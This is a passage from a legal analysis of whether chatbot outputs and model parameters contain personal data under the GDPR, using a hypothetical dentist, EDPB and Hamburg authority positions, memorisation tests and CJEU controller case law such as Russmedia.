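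This last rule would have been the most important for chatbots. It conflicts with the CJEU's position that a controller must consider what recipients can find out. It might have exempted providers from responsibility for descriptions that name no one and that only the user could connect to someone. It would have changed little for an answer that gives Lind's name, occupation and city, because the provider could identify her from these as easily as anyone else.

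In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In the EDPS's view, it contradicted the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The member states agreed, and their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text. On 19 November, a coalition of organisations was still appealing to EU lawmakers over the package (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The change is therefore still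 pending, but it is unlikely to pass against the member states' opposition.

### Is an invented statement personal data?

The hardest question about the definition is whether it covers a hallucination about a real person. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. "Any information" includes false information.
2. A statement can relate to a person even if it is not based on any information about them.
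3. The statement identifies a real, living person.

The statement is therefore personal data. Whether it identifies someone is a question of fact. In a case like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, identification is easy to establish because the answer combined his name with correct details of his life.

The GDPR's accuracy principle and right to rectification are the best evidence that false information counts as personal data, because otherwise there would never be anything to correct. In *Nowak*, the CJEU gave the example of an institute that mixes up two exam scripts and attributes one candidate's answers to another. The court called the result inaccurate data, although the answers reveal nothing true about the candidate who did not write them.

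The OLAF case supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The CJEU criticised the General Court for finding no inaccurate information in one paragraph of the press release. The General Court then reconsidered the case and awarded the researcher €50,000 in October 2025, as Wahl (2025) reports in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*. The court found that OLAF had unlawfully processed her personal data and had implied her guilt before any court had ruled. Greek courts found her innocent of all OLAF's charges. The release also contained correct details about her, so the judges did not have to decide whether an invented sentence would be personal data by itself.

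A conviction that a model invents for Lind can still be information about her, because the Court's test looks at content, purpose and effect, and does not require the information to have a source. One could object to the premise about origin that the invented conviction reveals only something about the model's probabilities, since no information about Lind's criminal record went into the sentence. But if a receptionist makes up an allergy and enters it in a patient's file, the entry is still about the patient and could influence her treatment, even though it isn't based on any information about her either.

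Pesch (2025) points out that language models can generate new false information even about people who do not appear in the training data, for example in response to a prompt that contains personal data. Pesch considers false factual statements about people in a model's output contrary to the GDPR's accuracy principle. This view presupposes that such statements are personal data. In a 2024 complaint about wrong birth dates in ChatGPT's answers, described in the National Law Review's *Watchdog Files GDPR Privacy Complaint Over ChatGPT’s Hallucinations* (2024), noyb made the same assumption, but a complaint is only one party's argument.

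Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, describe hallucinations as entirely new information, unlike errors that a model repeats from its training data. In their view, whether a hallucination is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The false conviction in a profile of Lind is personal data on this approach, as it is on the view that falsity is irrelevant. The two views lead to different results only if the reader can tell that the text is fiction.

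There are good reasons to treat fiction differently. A crime story about Lind teaches the user who asked for it nothing about her past. No one claims that the sentence about her conviction is true, so demanding a correction makes little sense. And if the definition covers every invented sentence about a real person, it also covers political satire and much of literature, as Purtova's criticism suggests.

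Under *Nowak*, one can accept most of this and still treat the sentence as personal data. The Court held that a candidate cannot have wrong exam answers corrected, because an exam is meant to record what the candidate knew, and the mistakes are part of that record. But it still treated the answers as personal data. Similarly, a text may have nothing to correct because it is meant as fiction, and still be personal data.

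Article 85 of the GDPR also requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including literary expression, and to provide exemptions where necessary. This suggests that lawmakers expected literary texts to contain personal data. However, novels about real people also contain true facts, and the exemptions may exist for those, so Article 85 does not settle whether invented details are personal data.

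A test based on appearance is hard to apply because its result depends on the reader. The user who asked for the crime story knows that the sentence about fraud is fiction, but a patient who receives a screenshot of that one sentence does not. This does not necessarily rule out the test, since the Court already accepts that information can be personal data for some recipients and not for others. But a provider often could not tell, when its system generates a text, whether the text meets the definition.

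The test would also need a rule for disclaimers. Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice may make readers more cautious, but it does not make a profile read as fiction. If it did, a provider could take all its answers outside the GDPR just by displaying one.

The Irish government and the Data Protection Commissioner argued in *Nowak* that the Court should consider the consequences of classifying exam scripts as personal data, since candidates would gain rights of access and correction. The Court rejected this argument because, without the classification, none of the law's principles, rights or supervision would apply to the scripts. The same reply can be made to people who fear that the GDPR will cover too much fiction. A broad definition leaves room to decide later which duties make sense for a story, whereas a narrow one rules out all of them from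 the start.

The case for treating hallucinations that look factual as personal data is therefore very strong. The case is weaker for obvious fiction, but treating it as personal data is still, on balance, the better reading of the case law. The CJEU could yet limit the definition for fiction, and it could reasonably base that limit on how a text appears to its likely readers.

A chatbot's answer can be personal data even if the model's parameters are not. According to the IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, Hamburg's data protection authority denies that parameters are personal data but holds that people can exercise their rights when an AI system processes personal data in its output.

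### Shared names and missing names

Suppose 30 people in Sweden are called Marta Lind, two live in Gothenburg, and one of those two is a dentist. An answer about "Marta Lind, a dentist in Gothenburg" identifies one person. An answer that mentions only the name could refer to any of the 30, but the user usually has one in mind. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant called Marta Lind will read the reply as a statement about the applicant. The answer then relates to her through the purpose of the question and through its effect on her application, and the employer knows who she is.

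A user may ask a chatbot about a name without having a particular person in mind. Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, gives the example of a question about "John Smith". The answer may describe him as a man and, if the question includes a job title, give a year of birth estimated from his likely seniority. If the user is only testing the chatbot, such an answer identifies nobody.

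Barczentewicz distinguishes such guesses, which the prompt implies, from personal data that the prompt does not imply but a model can output because they occur often in its training data. Like the tests of recall, this distinction helps to show what a model has memorised. It does not decide whether an answer is personal data, because an estimate of the applicant's age is about her even if the model derived it entirely from her job title.

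The answer does not need to repeat the name either. If a user asks about Marta Lind, the dentist, and the reply begins "She was probably born around 1980", the name is in the user's question. The CJEU held in *Nowak* that the information needed to identify someone does not all have to be held by one person, so it should not matter that it is split between a question and the answer below it.

If a chatbot confuses two people with the same name, its answer can be personal data about both. Suppose a court convicted another Marta Lind of fraud, and the chatbot attributes the conviction to the dentist. The statement relates to the dentist because it includes her occupation and city. It may also relate to the other woman if readers who know of her case can recognise it. Likewise, when Grok listed the addresses of namesakes in Futurism's test, each correct address was the personal data of whoever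 lived there, even though the user was not looking for them.

A different problem arises when a model invents a person who happens to resemble a real one. *The Concept of Generated Personal Data* examines who, if anyone, is the data subject when generative AI produces a "virtual person" who looks like someone real. For text, the OLAF judgment suggests that the test is whether readers could reasonably conclude that the description is about the real person. A made-up dentist who shares only Lind's first name and city would not meet this test, but one who shares her full name, clinic and hobby probably would, whatever the user intended.

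### The six answers about Marta Lind

1. The workplace answer is personal data. It identifies Lind by her name, occupation and clinic, and it makes no difference that the clinic's own staff page contains the same information.

2. The birth-date answer is also personal data. It contains no occupation or city, but very few people share both a name and a full date of birth, so the date helps to identify her as well as telling the user something about her. A wrong date would also be personal data if the user knew which Marta Lind the question was about, because the user would take it to be hers.

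3. The conviction answer is personal data despite being false. The profile is about a dentist in Gothenburg called Marta Lind, it presents the conviction as fact, and a patient who believed it might well choose another dentist. This result follows both from the view that falsity is irrelevant and from Meyerdierks and Jansen's distinction.

4. The illness answer is personal data even though the model only generated a guess. The definition includes opinions and assessments, and a statement of probability about a particular person is one. Replacing "probably" with "with a probability of 30%" would not change this. A general remark that numb fingers can be a symptom of multiple sclerosis would not be about Lind if it appeared in a medical textbook. As a reply to a question about what is wrong with her, it would relate to her through its purpose. An examiner's opinion is personal data about both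 the examiner and the candidate, but a language model is not a natural person, so Lind is the only data subject here.

5. The story answer contains personal data on either view, because it correctly describes Marta Lind as a dentist in Gothenburg. The dispute affects only the invented conviction. If the definition covers false statements of every kind, that sentence is personal data too, and this is the more likely result under the current case law. If the apparent character of the text is decisive, the sentence is not personal data for the user who asked for a story, but it could become so for someone who reads it without the rest.

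6. The refusal is personal data in a minimal sense, because it repeats Lind's name in reply to a question about her. Whether it reveals anything more depends on how the chatbot treats other people. Suppose one person in 1,000 is on the provider's blocklist. If the chatbot refuses to give anyone's home address, the refusal leaves the probability that Lind is on the list at 0.1%. If it refuses only for people on the list and, by mistake, for one in 1,000 of the others, the refusal raises that probability to about 50%. It would then suggest that she had asked the provider to block information about her, which is itself a fact about her that she may not want others to know.

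## Whether the model itself contains personal data

The birth-date answer is personal data about Marta Lind, but whether the model's parameters already contain her date of birth is a separate question. If they do, the GDPR covers the model as well as the prompts and answers. Nolte and colleagues conclude that anyone who uploads, downloads, stores or shares such a model is processing personal data and needs a legal ground. Lind could then also ask for access to her data in the model or for its erasure. If the parameters contain no personal data, the GDPR's duties apply only to training, prompts and answers.

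The difference is greatest for models that anyone can download. If a company keeps a copy on its server for a year without running it, then on the first view it is processing many strangers' personal data throughout that year, and on the second it is processing none.

Of the six answers about Lind, only the birth-date answer directly raises the question of whether the model contains personal data, because only that answer reproduces a fact from the training text. Personal data in an answer can also come from the input. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a model that spell-checks a CV and so outputs personal data even if its parameters don't contain that data.

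### The Hamburg authority's argument

The best-known case for the view that models contain no personal data is HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published in July 2024. The argument has four premises:

1. A language model works with fragments of language. It splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about anyone.
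2. The parameters represent only how such fragments relate to each other. That "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", the German for effort) is a pattern of the language and reveals nothing about a woman called Mia Müller.
3. Everything that the CJEU had so far treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, had a targeted association with a particular person or that person's property.
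4. Tokens and parameters have no such association.

The HmbBfDI concluded that a model's parameters do not relate to anyone, so it does not matter what means of identification somebody has. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model inside it. Nor does a developer's unlawful training make it unlawful for others to use the model. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregated findings.

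The first two premises are largely correct, but they do not support the conclusion. By the same reasoning, a phone book would contain no personal data because it consists of letters and digits. Nolte and colleagues point out that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, and that a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read it without software. They also reject the Danish comparison, because nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get information about that person.

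The HmbBfDI had anticipated a comparison with encrypted files. It argued that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore all of a model's training data. That difference is real, but information does not have to be complete to meet the definition of personal data, just as half of a patient register still contains personal data after the other half has burned.

The third premise treats a feature common to the cases the Court had decided as a condition. Under the Court's own, wider test, a link through content is enough, and a date of birth has such a link to Lind whether or not anyone stored it to describe her.

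The HmbBfDI also argued that even if a model does output training data, this usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and may be illegal in Germany. One well-known attack needed about $200 worth of queries, but the researchers then had to compare the results with nine terabytes of text to find out which were genuine. A plausible answer might also match the training data by chance.

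But a stranger can learn Lind's birth date without that comparison, which a researcher needs to prove memorisation. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen*, notes that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…". The HmbBfDI's point about effort is much stronger for facts that appeared only once or twice in training, because ordinary questions rarely bring them out.

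Nolte and colleagues add an experiment with the open model GPT-J 6B. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After they edited some of its parameters, it produced "Macron", while its output for an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. They take this as proof that the model stores personal data. The experiment does show that specific parameters help produce a specific fact about a person, but the edited model still produced "Trump" when they reworded the prompt, so the fact was not in one place like an entry in a table.

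### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in December, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and people may be able to extract it. National authorities must therefore assess each model individually.

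The EDPB distinguishes between two groups of models. The first group is designed to provide personal data about people in the training data, and the EDPB considers these models never anonymous. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Another is any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when asked about a specific person.

Any other model is anonymous only if two events are both insignificantly likely for every data subject:

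- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The assessment takes into account all the means that the controller or anyone else, including someone who obtains the model without permission, is reasonably likely to use. An authority may demand less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one open to the public. The controller has to document its claim that the model is anonymous. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

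This standard is very difficult to meet, because the whole model is non-anonymous if even one person's data come out easily. In one passage, the EDPB requires that no output relate to the people whose data the developer used for training, and Lind is one of them because of the sailing club's results pages. Read literally, that passage would count even her invented conviction against the model's anonymity, although the model had absorbed nothing about a conviction. The EDPB's explanation about absorbed information supports a narrower reading, in which only outputs that derive from the training data count.

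### Whether a general chatbot is designed to answer about people

The EDPB did not say which group the models behind general chatbots belong to. Providers want these models to answer factual questions, including many about people. Nolte and colleagues call memorisation an important and partly deliberate part of training, since a model without it could not give the location of the Eiffel Tower. A provider that wants its model to name the author of a novel can hardly claim that the name appears in the answer by accident.

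On the other hand, the Board wrote of models "specifically designed" for this purpose, and a voice clone is much more specialised than a chatbot. Language models were also a main reason for the Irish request, and the detailed test for the second group would be of little use for them if all the large ones belonged to the first. Providers also train many chatbots to decline questions about private individuals, so a model may be designed to answer questions about Albert Einstein but not about Lind.

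For today's large commercial models, the result is probably the same either way. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o and GPT-5 usually gave famous people's birth dates correctly, and famous people are data subjects too. A model that does this fails the second test even if nobody designed it to answer questions about people. Pesch also considers it highly likely or even certain that people can identify at least some data subjects from public general-purpose models. The design question matters more for a small model that only summarises documents, or for one trained to look people up on the web rather than answer from memory.

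### The prompt as a key

VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from a Swiss law firm, takes a position between the HmbBfDI's and the view that every model contains personal data. It treats the facts about people that survive training as pseudonymised data, meaning data that nobody can connect to a person without additional information. In its account, the prompt supplies that information. Nolte and colleagues also describe personal data in parameters as a form of pseudonymisation, but they conclude that the model is then personal data. For VISCHER, whether the model is personal data depends on who holds it and which prompts they are reasonably likely to enter.

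The firm proposes first establishing who writes the prompts and who sees the answers. The second step is to ask whether these people are reasonably likely to enter prompts that produce personal data not already in the input, and whether they can identify the person, taking into account their interest in doing so as well as their ability. The third is to vary the prompt's wording and the temperature. If a detail stays the same, it is presumably in the model, but if it keeps changing, the model is probably just filling a gap.

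The same model can therefore contain personal data for one organisation and not for another. A company that uses it only to translate manuals has no reason to ask about anyone's birthday, whereas the provider of a public chatbot must expect such questions. This view fits well with the CJEU's later judgment in the Banco Popular case. It also limits the duties of companies that only store a model, though they would still have duties if they passed it on to someone likely to ask such questions.

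The third step is based on how little of its training text a model can retain. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) put the training data of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 15 trillion tokens in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. The model has 70 billion parameters, or one for every 200-plus tokens, so they cannot plausibly preserve every fact about every person in the text.

VISCHER's position is weakest on private individuals. The firm suggests that the provider of a public chatbot could assume that users ask only about public figures, until other prompts turn up. But Holmen has already asked ChatGPT about himself, and patients and employers have obvious reasons to look people up. The comparison with a vault also makes the data sound safer than they are, because anyone can retrieve Lind's birth date by typing little more than her name.

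### A model that is right 3 times in 100

Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot for Marta Lind's date of birth 100 times, with web search off, and gets the correct date three times. That is more than 1,000 times as often as chance would produce it. But what we can conclude about the model's contents also depends on the pattern of the 97 wrong answers.

In the first pattern, the model always answers with a day in March 1981, but the day varies. A random guess at the day would be right once in 31 attempts. The model has retained the month and year but apparently not the day. VISCHER found almost exactly this when it asked GPT-4o for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems. The answer was always in October 1987, but the day was the 9th, the 14th or the 3rd, depending on the temperature. For "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October 1987 with fairly high probability.

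In the second pattern, the wrong answers are scattered over several decades, and no other date comes up more than once. In that case, the full date must have left some trace in the parameters, unless the model gives 14 March 1981 just as often for other people. The tester should check this by asking the same question about invented dentists, because models give some stock answers more often than others.

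| Position | Always March 1981, random day | Correct date three times, others scattered |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI, 2024 | No personal data in the model | No personal data in the model |
| EDPB | Not anonymous: month and year come out reliably | Probably not anonymous: 3% is hardly insignificant |
| Nolte and colleagues | Personal data, even if incomplete | Personal data if identification is reasonably likely |
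| VISCHER | Month and year in the model, day not | Probably not in the model, because the answer keeps changing |

The HmbBfDI would regard each answer as personal data in both cases. The other three positions agree on the first pattern, at least about the month and year, provided the chatbot's provider must expect questions about Lind.

The second pattern exposes a problem with VISCHER's third step. An answer that changes between attempts can still contain information, because some answers may come up far more often than chance would allow. Bortnikov and Gosten list a method that accounts for this by estimating how likely a target text is to appear within a given number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.03, the chance of at least one correct date in n attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. This is 3% for one attempt, about 50% for 23 and 95% for 100.

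A user who doesn't already know the date would not recognise it when it appeared. In the first pattern, repeating the question would not reveal the day, however many times the user asked, but in the second, someone who asked 100 times could pick the only date that came up repeatedly. A short program could do this in minutes.

A 3% rate is therefore low for a casual user but not for a persistent one. The EDPB's test covers both, since it includes data that people obtain deliberately. The estimate rests on only three correct answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even 0.6% is about 200 times the rate expected by chance.

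The example also shows that whether a model contains anyone's personal data is a separate question from whether it contains Lind's. A model can fail the EDPB's test because of what it has retained about celebrities and still contain nothing about Lind. Failing the test is enough to bring the model under the GDPR, but for Lind's own claims concerning the model, it matters whether it contains data about her.

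### How the German authorities' position has changed

The HmbBfDI has moved away from the view in its paper. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly gave up that view at a 2025 hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In May 2025, it told social media users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that nobody can currently remove their influence. This is not quite a statement that models contain personal data, since data can influence a model without remaining in it.

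The HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), states that the EDPB's Opinion, which the authority helped draft, replaces the Hamburg paper, and that the authority now applies it. In practice, the HmbBfDI still concentrates on the system around the model. When it reviewed LLMoin, a text assistant for public administration, it asked whether the system's instructions and filters sufficiently limited the risk of extracting personal data. It concluded that they did, given that only a limited group of staff could use the system.

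According to the HmbBfDI's review of a police video system, however, the developer still relied on the old argument that the models store only abstract parameters and no personal data. The developer also said that reconstructing specific recordings was practically impossible because the Hamburg footage made up a tiny share of the training data. This second reason is more relevant under the EDPB's test, which depends on what people can obtain from a model.

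Opinions elsewhere in Germany remain divided. The federal authority BfDI held a consultation on the subject in summer 2025 and evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, who presented the results for the authority, one sixth of respondents considered language models always anonymous, one sixth considered them never anonymous, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" view contradicts the Opinion. In December 2025, the joint conference of German data protection authorities called for legislation on personal data in the development, training and operation of AI models (DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025)).

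### California's statute and the copyright rulings

When the Hamburg paper appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described its finding as controversial. California soon legislated in the opposite direction with AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025. The act amended the state's consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information.

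This rules out the argument that numbers cannot be personal information because they are numbers. It does not clearly settle whether the parameters are personal information, because the statute refers to AI systems, and a system may be capable of outputting someone's address only because it can search the web. The statute also sets no minimum probability, so a system that is right 3 times in 100 would seem to be "capable". But California's law excludes much publicly available information, and that exclusion might well cover a birth date on a sailing club's website.

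In November 2025, two courts considered a similar question in copyright cases. In a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics were present in the parameters of OpenAI's models and that this amounted to copying, even though the models represent the lyrics only as probabilities. Simple prompts had been enough to make the models output the lyrics. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store or reproduce the photographs.

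Neither court was interpreting the GDPR. The question in copyright law is whether a model contains a copy of a work, while in data protection law it is whether the model contains information relating to a person. A model could retain Lind's birth date without retaining any sentence from the sailing club's website. The Munich judgment still undermines the HmbBfDI's original reasoning, because the court accepted that statistical parameters can contain a specific text. The evidence in that case was also easier to interpret than three correct dates in 100, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce long passages of a song by chance.

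## Who is responsible for an answer

If a chatbot falsely tells a patient that Marta Lind committed fraud, several parties may have contributed to the answer. The patient wrote the prompt, the provider trained the model, and another company may have built the product. Lind first has to find out which of them is a controller under the GDPR.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Under Article 4(7), the controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. Only essential decisions about means, or how the processing works, matter here. Under the EDPB's 2021 general guidelines on these roles, these include which data a system uses, whose data they are, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A processor may decide practical matters such as the software. A payroll firm can therefore choose its own program and remain a processor,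 but if it starts selling salary statistics, it becomes the controller for those sales because it is pursuing its own purpose.

Parties that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who performs which duty, but the data subject can exercise her rights against any of them, whatever they agreed. If several controllers are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

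These roles depend on what the parties do rather than what their contract calls them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, apply this to training data. A firm that scrapes websites on an AI developer's documented instructions may be a processor. If the firm compiled the dataset for its own purposes, it is responsible for the scraping, and the developer is responsible for the later training. If the two plan the model together and agree on what to scrape, they are joint controllers. The same definitions apply when a finished model answers questions.

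### Search engines, fan pages and plug-ins

The CJEU developed these definitions in cases about older web services. In *Google Spain* (2014), a search for Mario Costeja González's name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover debts. Google argued that it neither knew about nor controlled the personal data on other people's pages. The Court held that Google was still the controller of its own processing because it decided why and how its search engine worked, and because a search for a name gave users a structured overview of that person.

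*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German training company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. The company never saw the underlying data and could not change Facebook's system, but it could choose criteria for the statistics, such as visitors' age or location. The Court held that this influence made the company a joint controller, and that using someone else's platform did not release it from its duties.

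In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

A company can therefore be a controller without seeing the data, but only for the operations it influences. A chatbot provider cannot escape responsibility just because none of its employees read the answer about Lind. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, adds that joint controllers need not have equal influence or responsibility.

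### The Russmedia judgment

In August 2018, an unknown person posted an advert on a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advert falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000, and the second found for Russmedia because it considered the company merely a host. The third court referred the case to the CJEU (CJEU press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025).

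The Court ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers of the personal data in the advert. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, quotes the test, under which anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so takes part in determining its purposes and means, may be a controller. Russmedia's terms allowed it to modify users' adverts and pass them to partners. Russmedia also allowed anonymous adverts and set the conditions for their distribution.

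The Court also ruled that, before publication, a marketplace must identify adverts containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advert unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures against unlawful copying by other websites. The Court treated the claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive even though it was false.

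Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment extends. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concluded that marketplaces must screen users' content for personal data before publishing it. Korpisaari reads the judgment more narrowly, because the advert was sensitive, obviously harmful and anonymous, and finds no general duty to monitor everything users post. It is also unclear how much influence makes a platform a controller. Woods thinks the Court listed the relevant factors as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough. Korpisaari is unsure how much the ruling depended on Russmedia's unusually broad rights over the adverts.

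### From adverts to generated text

Russmedia distributed text that someone else had written. A chatbot provider has more influence over the text, because its own system generates it. The provider selects the training data, fine-tunes the model, writes the system instructions and decides when the chatbot may search the web. It does this for its own purposes, usually to sell subscriptions or attract customers. The reasoning for treating Russmedia as a controller therefore applies even more clearly to the provider of a consumer chatbot.

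Deciding how its search engine would respond to names in general was enough to make Google responsible for the results about Costeja González, even though it had never decided to tell anyone about him. A provider could likewise be responsible for an answer about Marta Lind, even if it had only decided to offer a system that answers questions.

It could also point out that its terms leave the rights in each answer to the user, whereas Russmedia reserved broad rights over the adverts. This objection is unlikely to succeed, because the Court's finding probably did not depend on those rights. Google was a controller without any such rights over the newspaper's notices.

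The duties that apply before publication are harder to transfer to chatbots. The Hamburg authority's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (HmbBfDI, 2026) states that the judgment and its duties apply only to platforms where users can publish content themselves, that is, make it available to an unlimited number of people. A chatbot usually shows its answer to one user, so other websites cannot copy it unless that user passes it on. An identity check would also make little sense for someone who only asks a question.

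Even so, the Court derived these duties from Articles 5(2), 24 and 25 of the GDPR, which require every controller to take measures suited to the risk. *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), quotes the Court's view that the risk of a violation is very high when an anonymous advertiser publishes sensitive data about someone else. A chatbot answer shown to one person carries less risk, but a provider may still need a filter that stops its chatbot from guessing at private individuals' illnesses. The Court has not yet ruled on whether providers need one.

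Some chatbots publish their answers. When Grok appeared to give Dave Portnoy's address in a reply on X, the system both generated the text and made it public. The Hamburg authority's limit on platforms' obligations would hardly help xAI in such a case, because it applies to content that users publish, and Grok's replies are the company's own output.

The judgment also weakens a possible defence under EU rules that protect hosts from liability for content their users supply. A sentence that the provider's own model generates is hardly such content. Even if a court decided that it was, the provider would face the ruling that Russmedia could not use this protection to avoid its GDPR duties. The Digital Services Act has since replaced these rules. Woods considers it unclear whether the Act's different wording changes the result, but the HmbBfDI expects the same result.

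### Is the user responsible?

The best argument for making the user responsible is that the user chooses the person, the question and the reason for asking. Without the prompt there would be no answer. On this view, a chatbot is a tool like a word processor, and nobody holds the maker of a word processor responsible for the letters people write with it.

The comparison works fairly well when a user pastes a paragraph about Lind and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, because the user supplied all the information. It fails for the birth-date answer, because the user does not know the date and it comes from text the provider selected for training. It fits the conviction answer even less well, since the user asked for a profile and never mentioned fraud.

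Users have more influence over the other kinds of answer. The user selected Lind's posts and asked for a diagnosis in the illness case, and asked for a crime story about a real woman in the story case. But the provider still has influence of its own. Russmedia was a joint controller even though the advertiser had supplied the entire advert, and a chatbot user typically supplies only a question. The user's influence therefore at most makes the user a controller as well.

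Contract terms do not shift this responsibility to users. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce that coordinated European authorities' investigations of ChatGPT objected to clauses that make users responsible for what they type, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public must expect people to enter personal data sooner or later. It said that if such data then appear in answers to others, OpenAI remains responsible and should not argue that it had prohibited users from entering them. The taskforce was discussing what users type in, but a company can equally expect users to ask about other people, such as their dentist.

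This does not make a provider liable for everything a determined user can obtain. Suppose someone spends an hour rewording a request until the chatbot gives out Lind's home address. The provider is still the controller, but it may not have broken the law if its safeguards were adequate. The CJEU similarly rejected strict liability for the copying of adverts, and Korpisaari notes that platforms may prove that their security measures were appropriate.

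### Private use and the Canadian decision

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). A patient who asks a chatbot about Lind before an appointment therefore owes her no duties under the GDPR, and the same usually applies to someone who looks up a new neighbour.

The CJEU interprets this household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer published information about her colleagues on a website, including one colleague's foot injury. The exemption did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the information. In *Ryneš* (2014), the exemption did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed the public footpath. A user who sends the crime story about Lind to one friend is probably exempt, but one who posts it on a public website is not. A landlord who uses a chatbot to check prospective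 tenants is not exempt either, because letting a flat is a commercial activity.

OpenAI tried to claim a similar exemption for itself, arguing that Canadian privacy laws do not apply to answers that ChatGPT's users generate and use for personal or domestic purposes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners rejected this, saying that the exemptions in some of those laws protect individuals, not organisations engaged in commercial activities. They added that the purpose must be exclusively personal or domestic, and they did not find it credible that this was the case for a company that sells subscriptions and access to its models.

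This reply is convincing. If the customer's purpose decided the matter, a company that sells background checks could avoid privacy law whenever a private person bought one. EU law leads to the same result, since the GDPR's preamble states that the regulation applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. The exemption applies to a person rather than to a piece of information, so the provider can have duties concerning an answer even when the user has none.

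However, a provider with duties for private conversations has a reason to monitor them. Korpisaari describes a similar paradox after Russmedia, where platforms may collect more data about the people who post adverts in order to protect the people who appear in them. Automatic filters reduce this problem for chatbots, but the filters still have to process what users write.

### Four arrangements

The table shows who is usually responsible for an answer about Lind in four common situations.

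| Situation | Controller for the answer | Role of the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Provider | Controller |
| Company's assistant built on a provider's model | Company, possibly jointly with the provider | Usually processor when running the model; controller for training it |
| Employee asks about a job applicant | Employer for asking and using the answer; on a consumer account, provider for generating it | Controller on a consumer account; usually processor on a business account |
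| Open-weight model run by another company | Company that runs the model | Controller for training and possibly for publishing the model |

All six test answers come from a **consumer chatbot**. Its provider has all of a controller's duties towards Lind, even when the chatbot only retrieves her workplace from the clinic's website, just as Google was responsible for its own search results. The clinic remains responsible for its staff page. The users in these examples have no GDPR duties as long as they keep the answers to themselves or share them only privately.

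**A company's assistant.** Suppose a dental insurer offers its customers an assistant that runs on a provider's model. The insurer writes the instructions, connects its own list of dentists and decides how long to keep the chats, so it is a controller. If the provider runs the model only on the insurer's instructions, it is a processor. Their contract must then require the provider to keep the data secure, help with data subjects' requests, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the provider also uses the chats to train its own models, it is a controller for that training.

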